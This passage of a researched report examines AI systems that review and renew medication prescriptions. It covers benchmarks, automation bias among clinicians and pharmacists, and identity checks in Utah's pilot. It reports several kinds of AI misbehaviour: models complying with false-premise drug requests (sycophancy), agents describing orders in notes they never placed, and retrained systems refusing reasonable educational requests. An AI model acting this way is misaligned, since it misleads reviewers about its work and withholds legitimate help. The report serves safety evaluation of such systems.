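Only 14% of the failures were factual errors. The oddest concerned Monomil XL, a brand of the angina drug isosorbide mononitrate. For one patient, the model implied that it contained the antiplatelet drug clopidogrel, for another that it was a calcium channel blocker, and for a third that it was an opioid. An automatic lookup in an official medicines list could prevent this sort of error. It would not have helped with most of the other failures, because the model had the relevant facts about the drug but misapplied them.

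The most common specific failure, found in 42 patients, was recommending action before gathering the necessary information. One patient took methotrexate together with an anti-inflammatory painkiller. The model correctly identified the interaction and advised withholding the methotrexate, which could have let a serious illness flare up. The clinician would have asked the specialist first. For another patient, who had an irregular heartbeat, the model recommended starting the anticoagulant apixaban without working out the risk of bleeding.

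The test's design is partly to blame, because the model had no way to request more information. Normand and colleagues recommend giving such systems that option, but *GPAgentBench-2K* (2026) gives some reason to doubt that models would use it. It tested 16 models on clinical cases in which declining to act for safety reasons could be the right choice, and reports that leading models that diagnosed accurately still broke safety constraints in more than half of the high-risk cases.

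The same failure is more dangerous in an assistant that talks directly to patients, because no clinician reads the advice first. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) reports that the assistants it tested passed 56% to 99% of its clinical safety checks. Some told patients to pause metformin or stop methotrexate immediately, without suggesting they confirm this with a clinician. The problem was worst in one of the weakest systems, so a patient's risk depends heavily on which assistant they use.

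Two of the NHS cases are directly relevant to renewals. The frail 80-year-old had stopped aspirin, a statin and two other heart medicines nine months earlier. The model treated each absence as a mistake and recommended restarting all four drugs. An AI agent that did this at a pharmacy would send new requests for drugs that had been deliberately stopped long before. In the other case, a woman took ramipril as a 2.5 mg and a 1.25 mg tablet, because no single tablet contains her dose of 3.75 mg. The model mistook the second prescription for a duplicate and advised stopping it. Real duplicates are common enough that pharmacies want software to find them, but software that removes them automatically could also cut a correct dose by a third.

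The model's answers also varied when the team ran each case ten times. When it initially flagged a patient, it flagged them again 96.4% of the time, but when it initially cleared a patient, it cleared them again only 62.9% of the time. Its advice was also worse for patients on many medicines. The average score fell from 0.83 for people taking up to four medicines to 0.65 for those taking 15 or more.

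These results probably overstate the model's performance somewhat, because the clinician saw its answers while judging each case and may have deferred to them. The other models the team tested were smaller or specially trained on medicine, and they scored lower. The team did not test any leading commercial models, so the 46.9% is weak evidence of how well today's best models would perform. The same types of failure may persist even if scores improve, since a larger model would still lack information from conversations that nobody entered in the record.

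### Missed interactions and other omissions

A model can miss an interaction even if it can reproduce the textbook entry for both drugs. In the NHS study, the model often missed a high anticholinergic burden, which is the combined effect of several drugs that block the same chemical messenger. It also failed several times to identify that a patient on methotrexate lacked the folic acid that should accompany it. Finding the first problem requires adding up small effects across the whole medication list, and finding the second requires detecting that a drug is missing.

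Drug interactions also seem to be a weak point in hospital specialties. *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety* (Ong, Jin and colleagues, 2025) studied a medication safety tool across 16 specialties. *MDIA* (2026), which describes a separate diagnostic system, reports that safety scores in that study were lowest for drug interactions and absolute contraindications (conditions in which a patient should never receive the drug). Conventional pharmacy software already performs many of these checks with fixed rules.

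Omissions account for most of the serious errors in some tests of medical advice. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) compares 20 language models and four clinical AI tools on 1,100 tasks based on questions that primary care doctors sent to specialists. Following the AI's advice could have caused severe harm in up to 24.6% of cases, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. *IatroBench* (2026) found a similar pattern in six models. For example, GPT-5.2 averaged 1.13 on the paper's scale of harm by omission and 0.09 on its scale of harm by wrong advice. However, a version of Claude Opus did the scoring, and Opus was also one of the models tested.

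By contrast, Normand and colleagues cite a study by Asgari and colleagues of AI-written consultation notes, in which invented content was far more likely than missing content to matter clinically. The difference may be due to the tasks. Advice can be dangerous because it leaves out a test or a warning, whereas a note is supposed to record what happened, and an invented entry may mislead everyone who reads it later. A renewal request combines the two tasks, since it reports the patient's history and recommends continuing a drug.

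### Brand names, generic names and false premises

Acetaminophen and Tylenol are the same drug, so the only truthful response to a request to explain why one is safer is to point this out. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) used requests like this to test whether models would go along with a false premise. They asked five models for text that treated a drug's brand and generic names as different drugs, using 50 pairs of names. They had shown in earlier work that these models could match such names almost perfectly.

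GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied with all 50 requests. The smaller of two Llama 3 models from Meta complied with 47. The larger one refused most often, but only 21 times. The models therefore can't have complied because they didn't know the drug names. Chen and colleagues blame the way developers train models to be helpful, which rewards carrying out a request more than questioning it. This tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy is usually called sycophancy.

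A patient could trigger this mistake by accident. Suppose someone tells an assistant that they take Lipitor in the morning and atorvastatin at night, and asks it to renew both. They may have been switched to the generic and kept taking the brand as well, doubling their dose. An assistant that accepts the premise that these are different drugs would request both renewals.

Simple changes to the instructions helped a lot. When the researchers told the models that they could refuse and prompted them to recall the facts about the drugs first, GPT-4 and GPT-4o refused 47 of the 50 requests and gave the right reason. But the smallest model often refused without a correct explanation. Chen and colleagues also point out that these reminders don't scale, because somebody has to know in advance which fact the user will get wrong.

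Extra training worked more generally. The team trained two of the models on 300 illogical requests paired with good refusals, then tested them on cancer drugs that were not in the training set. GPT-4o-mini's refusals rose from 12 to 100 out of 100, and 79 of them gave the correct reason. However, the two retrained models complied with only 15 and 12 of 20 reasonable requests, although they explained their refusals. *MDIA* reports the same trade-off after its developers extended a drug safety check to every type of task. The system began to refuse educational questions that merely mentioned a drug, and its overall score dropped by 13.8 percentage points in a small test.

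All five models in Chen's study are now old, so the 100% compliance rate may not apply to current ones. The result still shows that a model can score well on drug names and yet answer incorrectly when a question contains a mistake. Hostile text can also steer a model's medical advice.

### Misheard names and miscalculated doses

There is much less evidence on misheard drug names. Amazon's researchers tested only electronic prescriptions. They note that spoken and faxed orders are more prone to error and that pharmacies often process them by hand, but they leave speech recognition to future work. If software transcribes "penicillin" as "penicillamine", an example given by the pharmacist Julia Scott, the language model cannot check the original audio. Telephone agents already take refill requests, so the lack of published error rates for drug names is a serious gap.

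Language models get dose calculations wrong for a different reason. Without a calculator, they produce digits the way they produce words, so a plausible number can be wrong. In *Medmarks*, models averaged 0.439 out of 1 on a test of medical calculations without a calculator. That average includes many small models, so it is a poor guide to how the best ones perform. The obvious remedy is to have ordinary software do the arithmetic, which it can do exactly.

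A model that uses a calculator can still enter the wrong numbers. *MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) includes a task in which the model checks a patient's latest potassium result and orders a supplement if the level is below a threshold. The model is told to order 10 milliequivalents for every 0.1 that the result falls below a target of 3.5, so a patient at 3.1 needs 40 milliequivalents. The model can multiply correctly and still order the wrong dose because it used an old result, opened another patient's record or confused the units.

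### Placing orders in a record system

*MedAgentBench* was an early test of whether models can carry out tasks in a medical record system in addition to answering questions. Two doctors wrote 300 tasks, such as finding a result, recording a blood pressure or ordering a test. Jiang and colleagues built a simulated record system with de-identified data from 100 real patients and gave each of 12 models one attempt at every task.

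Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the highest overall success rate, at 69.67%. It succeeded on 85.33% of the tasks that only required finding information, but on 54% of those that required changing the record. These scores date from early 2025, and developers have since replaced the models tested. Some of the failures weren't medical mistakes. For example, a model that correctly reported a result of 5.4% in a full sentence failed the task because the grader accepted only a bare number.

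The test also provides very little evidence about prescribing. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) found that only three of the 300 tasks require a medication order. The simulated system acknowledges orders without saving them, so the test checks what the model tried to send rather than what ended up in the record.

Ghafouri also checked how well the test's own grader detects unsafe steps. She inserted a single error into each of a set of correct runs, for example by deleting the laboratory check that should come before an order. The grader passed all 38 runs with a missing check because the final order was still correct. In practice, an agent that skipped the check would send the same order for a patient whose result made it dangerous. The flaw was rarer in ordinary runs, where a stricter set of rules flagged nine of the 587 that the grader had passed. In all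 nine, the agent had correctly placed no order but had never looked up the result that justified this.

*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) is a newer test that comes closer to a doctor's work. It adapts 100 tasks from real cases in which primary care doctors consulted specialists. The agent has to search the patient's record, decide on a plan, create the orders and write a note, which takes 27 steps on average. Scoring software then checks whether the orders exist in the record system with the right drug, dose and frequency.

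OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best of the 12 models, completing 46.3% of the tasks, followed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with 31.7%. GPT-5.5 was also inconsistent, with a 57.4% chance of completing a task at least once in three attempts but only a 28% chance of completing it all three times. The models dated from April 2026 or earlier, so newer ones may well do better.

To complete a task, the agent has to pass every checkpoint, and tasks have an average of 6.7 checkpoints. An agent that passed each one 89% of the time, independently of the others, would complete only about 46% of tasks, so a score of 46.3% does not mean that more than half of the orders were wrong. Requiring every checkpoint is reasonable for prescribing, because an order with the correct drug but no dose isn't much use, but it makes the score hard to compare with a percentage of correct answers.

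Liu and colleagues compared GPT-5.5 with Claude Opus 4.6 and found that both left out a dose, a monitoring plan or a safety warning more often than they reached an outright wrong conclusion, which was rare. Claude Opus 4.6 also made statements that contradicted patients' charts. For example, it said one patient was not taking a drug to reduce stomach acid, although the chart listed pantoprazole.

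When the two models failed to carry out an action, it was usually because the agent described the correct order in its note but never created it. A doctor who read the note would reasonably believe that the patient's medicine was on its way. A chatbot that only gives advice can hardly make this error, and no test based on questions would find it. It is one of the easier errors to catch, because simple software can compare the note with the list of orders.

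Language models grade part of *PhysicianBench*, which adds some uncertainty to its results. Ghafouri gave six other models the full record of each run and asked them to find the errors she had planted. They caught most of the wrong-patient and wrong-dose errors, but when the agent had misreported a clinical value, a majority flagged the error in only 35% of the runs. Sometimes a model described the contradiction in its explanation but still labelled the run safe. MedGemma, which has special medical training, missed four of nine tenfold overdoses that the other five models caught.

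Even *PhysicianBench* doesn't test renewals. Liu and colleagues list medication management among the work they have yet to add. A renewal takes fewer steps than a specialist consultation, so an agent might succeed at renewals more often. But an agent at a pharmacy would have access to far less of the patient's record than the agents in this test had.

### From a wrong answer to a harmed patient

None of these tests observed harm in a patient. Normand and colleagues came closest, by asking a clinician what would probably happen if someone followed the model's faulty advice without checking it. The clinician expected no harm from 48.3% of the failures, mild harm from 43.5%, moderate harm from 7.5%, and death from none. In the one failure that could have caused severe harm, the model advised stopping verapamil immediately, without accounting for the drug's role in controlling the patient's heart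 rate.

These estimates are only partly reassuring. They concern long-term medicines, where a mistake often takes time to do harm and someone may notice it first. The same failure rate would be more worrying for insulin or in an emergency. The sample of 277 patients is also too small to reveal a fatal error that occurs once in several thousand reviews, and an automated renewal service could quickly carry out that many.

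Evidence from real care is scarce. Normand and colleagues describe a systematic review of AI in medication safety that found only one study in a real clinical setting and was inconclusive about whether such systems reduce harm. They also cite a trial by Korom and colleagues that covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi. Clinicians with an AI safety check made 13% fewer treatment errors than colleagues without it, and the researchers detected no case in which the AI's advice caused harm. Patient-reported outcomes differed only slightly between the two groups, and the difference could have been due to chance. The clinicians made every decision themselves, so the trial cannot show what would have happened if the software had issued the prescriptions.

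## Do doctors and pharmacists catch the errors?

The usual reassurance about AI mistakes is that a doctor or pharmacist, often called the "clinician in the loop", checks the output before the patient gets the medicine. How well this check protects patients depends on how many errors the clinician notices. In experiments on prescribing, reviewers with computer help caught from 22% to 98% of the errors, depending largely on whether the computer was right.

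### Why checking a draft differs from deciding

A doctor deciding without a draft whether to continue a drug has to ask what it is for and whether anything has changed, but can approve a finished renewal request after asking only whether anything looks wrong. Whoever wrote the request also chose which facts to include, and in the invented lisinopril case they left out the high potassium result.

The same difficulty arises with AI-drafted consultation notes. *For the record*, a review of software that turns speech into clinical notes, cites a study in which human checking cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. But the review also reports that omissions may be particularly hard to spot, because the reader has to notice that something is missing. A doctor who took part in the consultation can compare the note with memory, but one covering for a colleague has no memory of the patient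 to check a renewal request against.

### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead someone to miss a problem because the software didn't flag it, or to follow the software's incorrect advice. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues tested for both mistakes with 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree (*Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, 2017).

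The students prescribed for nine fictional patients in a simulated prescribing system. Each patient's list included one drug that was clearly unsafe for them. In a third of the scenarios the software gave no alerts, and in another third it warned about the unsafe drug. In the rest it missed the unsafe drug and warned about a safe one.

| Alerts | Students missed the unsafe drug | Students left out the safe drug |
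|---|---|---|
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| Wrong | 77.8% | 64.3% |

The researchers had warned the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and told them to always check the drug reference in the same system. This advice clearly wasn't enough. Interruptions and longer medication lists made no significant difference. The design may exaggerate the effect somewhat, since a student who had just acted on the false alert may have thought the problem was solved and stopped looking.

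Students are probably easier to mislead than practising clinicians, but experience gives only partial protection. *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated breast X-rays. They saw suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten were all correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. A renewal service that is right for months could build the same trust before its first serious mistake.

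Training in AI doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. They diagnosed six fictional patients and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three patients. These doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those who received sound advice. The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether the misled doctors would have done better on their own.

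These experiments used fictional cases or simulated advice, but there is also some evidence from real care. *Black Box Warning* cites a study of heart traces that a computer had wrongly read as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians rejected most of the wrong readings but accepted them in a quarter of cases, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary treatment with heart rhythm drugs and anticoagulants.

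### Pharmacists with right and wrong advice

The most relevant experiment for pharmacies studied the last step before the medicine leaves, when a pharmacist checks whether the tablets in the bottle match the label. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025) asked 30 US pharmacists to compare photographs of filled bottles with reference pictures. Each pharmacist judged 100 bottles alone and 100 with help from an AI that recognises pills.

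Half of the pharmacists saw only whether the AI had marked the imprint, colour, shape and score line as matching. The other half also saw a chart of the AI's confidence. The AI is normally right about 98.5% of the time, but the researchers chose images on which it was right only 79% of the time so that the pharmacists would see enough of its mistakes. The table gives the percentage of correct decisions.

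| Bottle and AI advice | No AI | AI without confidence chart | AI with confidence chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong drug, AI advises rejecting it | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong drug, AI advises accepting it | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| Right drug, AI advises accepting it | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right drug, AI advises rejecting it | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |

Good advice clearly helped the pharmacists find wrong drugs. Lester and colleagues also conclude that the confidence chart protected pharmacists against bad advice to accept a wrong drug, but they had very little data on this. Each pharmacist saw only two such bottles, for a total of 30 decisions in each group, so 76.7% and 83.3% represent 23 and 25 correct rejections. The figures for pharmacists without AI also come from a different set of images.

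The conditions were easier than in a real pharmacy in at least one way, since nearly a quarter of the bottles held the wrong drug and the pharmacists had good reason to stay alert. The researchers cite an estimate that 1.5% of prescriptions in real pharmacies involve a dispensing error, and note that attention declines during long, repetitive work. The average US community pharmacy dispensed about 1,215 prescriptions a week in 2022, and checking takes up 30% to 48% of a pharmacist's time.

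Pharmacists can also compare two pictures without knowing anything about the patient, since everything they need is on the screen, but they can rarely check a renewal that way.

### Alert fatigue

People can also trust software too little. Alert fatigue is the habit of dismissing warnings because so many turn out not to matter. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies, found that clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of prescribing alerts. In *Mixed methods study of medication-related decision support alerts experienced during electronic prescribing* (2018), Bell, Garfield and colleagues watched prescribers on three cardiology wards in an English hospital override 69% of 199 alerts.

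Overriding an alert can be the right decision. Across the 23 studies, reviewers judged between 29.4% and 100% of overrides appropriate, and for drug interaction alerts the range was 0% to 95%. The hospitals and types of alert evidently differ too much for the override rate alone to show whether patients are at risk.

Doctors and pharmacists miss errors in large part because so many of the alerts they see are irrelevant. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians’ Responses With a Medication-Related Clinical Decision Support* examined a system that produced 39,286 alerts for 374,133 medication orders. The researchers checked 382 of the alerts against patients' records and found that only 28 (7.3%) were clinically relevant. They had deliberately picked 20 drugs whose alerts doctors often overrode, so the share for all alerts is probably higher. Even so, a doctor who dismisses an alert for one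 of these drugs without reading it will nearly always be right, and dismissing them may be a habit by the time an important one appears.

False alarms are hard to avoid when errors are rare, even with an accurate checker. The following figures are an illustration and do not come from a study. Suppose a clinic receives 10,000 requests, of which 100 are wrong. A checker finds 90% of the wrong ones and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones:

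- Correct flags: 90% of 100 = 90
- False alarms: 5% of 9,900 = 495
- Total flags: 90 + 495 = 585
- Share of flags that are correct: 90 ÷ 585 = about 15%

Ten wrong requests pass without a flag. At one minute each, the 585 flags take just under ten hours to review, compared with about 167 hours for all 10,000 requests. But the staff will soon learn that more than five in six flags are false. If they start to dismiss a third of the correct flags along with the false ones, another 30 wrong requests get through, for a total of 40.

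In this example, reducing false alarms would help more than finding the last ten errors. If the checker flagged 1% of the sound requests instead of 5%, there would be 99 false alarms, and nearly half of all flags would be correct.

### People and language models together

In a study published in Cell Reports Medicine in 2025, Ong and colleagues asked six hospital pharmacists to find 91 errors planted in 40 complicated fictional cases, with and without a review by the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On average, the pharmacists found 46% of the errors alone and 61% with the model's help. The model found 51% when tested alone.

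The differences between the three arrangements were not statistically significant (p = 0.38), which is unsurprising with six pharmacists. The model seemed most useful for errors that could cause serious harm. Working alone, it found 52% of these errors, and pharmacists who used it found 66%.

For wrong doses, however, accuracy fell from 52% to 43% when pharmacists had the model's help. Ong and colleagues compare this with a finding that inaccurate AI predictions made radiologists perform worse. If the drop is real, a tool can improve average accuracy while making people worse at detecting one of the most dangerous types of error.

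A newer study, *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026), found a much larger benefit. It used 213 real prescriptions from a Chinese teaching hospital, 62 of which experts had judged inappropriate. Two junior pharmacists checked each prescription, one unaided and the other with AI. The model, Qwen3-14B, was small enough to run on the hospital's own server, and the software gave it the official package insert for each drug.

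| | Inappropriate prescriptions caught, of 62 | Sound prescriptions wrongly flagged, of 151 |
|---|---|---|
| Pharmacist alone | 34 (55%) | 9 |
| Model alone | 62 (100%) | 15 |
| Pharmacist with model | 61 (98%) | 5 |

Average review time also fell, from 2.33 minutes to 1.12. The pharmacists rejected 10 of the model's 15 false alarms, but they also rejected one correct warning, and the error it flagged was the only one they missed. In this study, the pharmacists mainly filtered out false alarms from a model that had already found the errors.

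The 98% is weaker evidence about human review than it looks, because the model flagged every inappropriate prescription and the pharmacists never had to find an error it had missed. That is the task on which automation bias did so much harm in the experiment with medical students. Liu and colleagues warn that busy pharmacists may neglect unflagged prescriptions.

The sample also covered a narrow range of errors. In 51 of the 62 inappropriate prescriptions, the drug did not suit the recorded diagnosis, and none of the 62 contained a significant drug interaction. Errors were unusually common in the sample. The researchers calculate that about 80% of the model's flags were correct, but that about 35% would be correct if only 5% of prescriptions were faulty.

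Other models have done much worse at a similar task. *Performance of large language models in prescription review* (Huang, Sun and Liu, 2026) tested five models on 100 prescriptions from a Chinese pharmacists' competition, with 270 known problems. Kimi K2 found the most problems, 70%, and OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini found the fewest, 45%. On average, the models found only 41% of the cases in which the drug did not match the diagnosis, the type of error that Qwen3-14B caught reliably in the hospital. The package inserts may explain part of this difference, but the competition cases may also have been harder.

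### The case for trusting the machine

Supporters of automation can reasonably object that critics compare AI with an ideal reviewer who doesn't exist. Without help, the medical students caught 51% of the unsafe drugs, the hospital pharmacists 46% of the planted errors and the junior pharmacists 55% of the inappropriate prescriptions. These groups and tasks are too different to average, but all three results suggest that ordinary human review misses many errors. *Human-Level and Beyond* (2025) reports that language models consistently outperformed pharmacists at reviewing prescriptions from eight training textbooks.

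The Nairobi trial provides supporting evidence from real care. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) reports that the trial's 13% reduction in treatment errors meant one fewer error for about every 14 visits. A machine also doesn't get tired towards the end of a shift.

Putting a person in charge of a good model does not always help, either. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites a randomised study in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though the model performed well alone.

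This is a strong argument for having software check what people prescribe, but a weaker one for letting software prescribe without a person, because textbook cases come with the facts needed to solve them. *Human-Level and Beyond* partly acknowledges this when it warns that its standardised cases may not capture real practice.

Doctors also catch some of the model's own mistakes. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported clinically significant invented details in 6.5% of an AI system's answers. They usually noticed such details, and assessments by cardiologists using AI contained fewer errors overall.

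It matters whether the clinician or the AI goes first. In Nairobi and in the Chinese hospital, the AI checked decisions that clinicians had already made. When an AI agent drafts a renewal, the clinician has to find the AI's mistakes. Far less research covers this arrangement, and the studies of misleading advice are the closest available substitute.

### How a better system can let more errors through

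A more accurate AI can still lead to more harm if it makes reviewers less careful. Suppose staff write 100 wrong requests and a reviewer catches 80% of them, so 20 get through. The clinic then introduces an AI that reduces the number of wrong requests to 50. The reviewer comes to trust it and catches only half of the wrong requests, so 25 get through and patients receive five more wrong medicines than before.

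To keep the number from rising above 20, the reviewer would have to catch at least 60% of the AI's errors. An AI that halves the errors is an improvement only if the share the reviewer misses stays below twice what it was.

When the alerts were wrong, the share of unsafe drugs that the medical students missed rose from 49% to 78%, or 1.6 times as high. An AI that halved the errors would still have left them better off. Among the very experienced radiologists, the share of wrong ratings roughly tripled, from 18% to 55%, which would more than cancel that benefit. The pill-checking pharmacists' results barely changed, but there were only 30 decisions in each group. A developer's accuracy figures therefore cannot show whether its software will make a clinic safer unless someone also measures how well the reviewers catch its errors.

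### When a reviewer does make the system safer

Clinician review makes a system safer only if the reviewer has enough time, access to the relevant facts, a view independent of the AI's account, and the authority to refuse.

**Time.** Even with about 12 minutes for each case, the unaided pharmacists in Ong and colleagues' study identified fewer than half of the problems. A doctor with dozens of renewal requests to review between appointments is unlikely to do better. AI can save some time, as it did in the Chinese hospital, where it roughly halved the length of a review. The safety benefit disappears if managers then give each pharmacist twice as many prescriptions.

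Even a careful reviewer will often repeat the AI's mistake if they have only the information it had. The Chinese model, for example, checked each prescription without data on the patient's earlier medicines, allergies or kidney function, so it could compare a dose with the package insert but not check whether the dose suited the patient's kidney function. Reviewers help most when they can open records the AI couldn't access or ask the patient.

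Reviewers may judge a case differently once they have read the AI's answer. The evidence is mixed on whether it helps to have them decide first. *Effects of AI Assistance Timing on Pharmacists’ Trust in Automated Pill Recognition* (Kim, Rowell and colleagues, 2026) cites one experiment in which doctors diagnosed more accurately when the advice came after their own decision, and another in which veterinary radiologists did worse in that order because they rarely changed their minds.

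Kim and colleagues tested an AI that showed its advice only when it differed from the pharmacist's decision. When it challenged a correct decision, pharmacists' trust in it fell by about two points more, on a 100-point scale, than when its advice had been visible from the start. That extra loss of trust is small, and may be acceptable if pharmacists really do make their first judgement independently. Similarly, the agreement rate in Utah's trial would be more informative if the reviewing physicians had decided before they saw the AI's answer.

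An AI's explanation of its answer is a poor substitute for an independent check, because it may repeat the AI's mistake. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, doctors who received a misleading answer from a model often kept their original answer or switched to a worse one, and showing them the model's reasoning did not reduce the effect. For a renewal, the reviewer would do better to look at the latest test results and the discharge summary before reading the request.

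**Authority to refuse.** In all the prescribing experiments, participants could reject the AI's advice without consequences. In a pharmacy, a refusal can lead to several phone calls and send a patient home without tablets. Staff may also be unsure what their employer and the law expect of them. A British commission on AI in healthcare reported in September 2026 that professionals still need clarity about their responsibilities (Marshall, 2026, *Pharmacists must not be trapped by the promise of AI efficiencies*). A refusal also has to stop an AI agent from sending the same request to another doctor.

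A low refusal rate is hard to interpret because a reviewer who approves 99% of requests may be working with an AI that rarely makes mistakes or may have stopped reading the requests. A clinic could find out which by occasionally adding a wrong request to the queue and recording whether the reviewer notices. It would need a safeguard to stop that request from reaching the pharmacy.

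## How is it established who is asking, and with what authority?

A doctor who receives a renewal request normally assumes that the patient wants the medicine and that someone has checked who the patient is. Neither assumption is safe when software sends the request. Anyone who gets into a patient's account can ask in the patient's name, and an AI agent can ask when nobody wants the medicine. A renewal service therefore has to establish four things:

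- the person asking is the patient, or someone the patient has allowed to ask
- this patient really held this prescription
- the prescriber exists, holds a licence and made the order
- the software is entitled to act for the patient or the prescriber

A request can pass most of these checks and still be wrong, as some invented cases show:

| Request | What is genuine | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
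| A man photographs his wife's tablets and asks for more from his own account | His identity, her label, her doctor | He never held the prescription |
| A son logs in as his mother and renews a drug she has decided to stop | Her account, her prescription, her doctor | She is not the one asking |
| A caller orders a drug under a real doctor's name and licence number | The patient and the licence | The doctor made no such order |
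| An AI agent asks for a medicine because a date has arrived | The patient, the prescription, the doctor | Nobody told it to ask |

For ordinary long-term medicines, honest mistakes are probably a bigger problem than fraud, since a stranger has little to gain from someone else's atorvastatin. Fraud matters more for drugs that people misuse or resell, and the strictest US rules apply to those drugs.

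### The checks in Utah's agreement

Utah's contract with Doctronic, the company whose AI renews prescriptions there, describes its identity checks in unusual detail. They are in Schedule B of the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). The title still contains the word "draft", but the state and the company signed the document in October 2025. Schedule B is Doctronic's own proposal, which the agreement obliges it to follow. The steps are:

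1. The patient opens a free account on Doctronic's website.
2. An outside company, probably CLEAR or ID.me, verifies the patient's identity to a federal standard called IAL2.
3. The patient uploads a photograph of an old prescription label or the current bottle, showing the drug, the dose and the prescribing information. Doctronic's AI reads the details and matches the name to the verified identity.
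4. Doctronic asks Surescripts, the prescription network, for the patient's most recent prescription. If that has a different dose or schedule, the case goes to a clinician licensed in Utah.

IAL2 is the middle of three levels of identity proofing in guidelines from NIST, the US standards institute. The checking company collects evidence such as a driving licence, confirms that it is genuine and matches reliable records, and then confirms that it belongs to the applicant. Online, the company usually does this last step by comparing a selfie with the photograph on the document, although the guidelines also allow methods without a face comparison. The current revision, published in 2025, adds controls against forged images and against attackers who replace the camera's video with a fake one.

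NIST treats logging in separately from identity checks, with its own levels. Even a perfect identity check when a patient opens an account doesn't show who is using it six months later.

According to Schedule B, the identity check also stops a patient from using multiple accounts to collect several renewals. It can do this only within Doctronic, so a patient could still ask Doctronic and their own doctor for the same medicine in the same week. Only the Surescripts query or the pharmacist would be likely to detect the duplicate.

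The label photograph and the Surescripts query make up for some of each other's weaknesses. A label can be years old, and anyone with image-editing software can change the name on it, whereas a patient cannot easily alter the network's records. But those records show what pharmacies received or supplied, while the bottle shows what the patient has at home. If the two disagree, someone should find out why before renewing any prescription.

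Suppose a father and son are both called James Miller. The son proves his identity but photographs his father's bottle by mistake, and the names match. A Surescripts query that also uses the son's date of birth should find no such prescription. Schedule B covers a query that finds a newer prescription, but not one that finds nothing. A separate rule escalates conflicting information to a doctor and might apply here, but the agreement would be safer if it treated a missing record as a reason to stop.

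Strict checks also turn away people with a legitimate claim. A woman who has changed her name since her last prescription may fail the label match, as may someone whose label has smudged. Schedule B gives such patients an email address for technical support rather than sending them straight to a clinician, so a patient with three tablets left could be unable to get more because a photograph was blurred.

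### What patients meet on the website

Accounts of the live service describe somewhat different checks. Axios' *Utah permits nation's first AI drug prescriptions* (2026) reported in January that patients confirm they are in Utah and share selfies and photo ID, and that the site then lists their medicines. Medical Economics (2026) reported that the ID and selfie are compared with existing records.

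Healthesystems' *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Pilot* (2026) listed the same steps, plus choosing a pharmacy in the state and paying a $4 fee. It also cited Doctronic's co-founder Adam Oskowitz, who said the company confirms earlier prescriptions in a shared database connected to about 95% of pharmacies. Doctronic's own account, *Utah AI Prescription Renewal Program* (2026), was last updated in July.

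| Check | Signed agreement | Accounts from January 2026 | Doctronic's page, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location | Limits the service to Utah residents, but Schedule B has no location step | Patient confirms being in Utah | Geolocation at every request |
| Identity | IAL2 check by an outside company | Photo ID and selfie | A check at every request, method not given |
| Photograph of label or bottle | Required | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
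| Prescription history | Surescripts query | Earlier prescriptions looked up in a database | Surescripts query |

The missing photograph is the most important difference. Doctronic may still ask for it at a stage these accounts leave out, or the state may have dropped the requirement, since the agreement lets the office's director amend Schedule B in writing. If the photograph is no longer required, the database is the only proof that the patient held the prescription, and patients whose pharmacy is among the roughly 5% outside the database would have no way to prove it.

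The live service seems to have stricter identity checks than the contract describes. Schedule B describes one verification near the start of the process, while Doctronic says that patients verify their identity and location each time they request a renewal. The repeated check would stop a son who knows his mother's password if it includes a new selfie, but not if it requires only the password.

The agreement covers Utah residents, but geolocation can at best show where a device is. A location check could therefore accept a tourist in Salt Lake City and reject a Utah resident on holiday in Nevada. An up-to-date address on the identity document would help.

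An Axios reporter tried to renew a normally eligible prescription in Salt Lake City, but the service refused and moved the reporter to a video consultation. This is a reasonable way to fail because the patient still reaches a doctor, though we can't tell from one case how often it happens.

A second company now has permission to renew existing prescriptions in Utah. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes August AI's pilot, in which the system verifies the patient's identity and then compares each request with Surescripts data. The patient does not need any contact with the original prescriber.

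None of these checks would have prevented the renewal in the invented lisinopril case. The woman is the patient, the bottle is hers, and the most recent prescription on the network is for lisinopril at the usual dose. Only clinical notes would show that a doctor had stopped the drug. In May 2026, the state considered whether the pilot should require access to patients' existing health records (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Policy Memorandum*, 2026).

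### A real prescriber who has not seen the request

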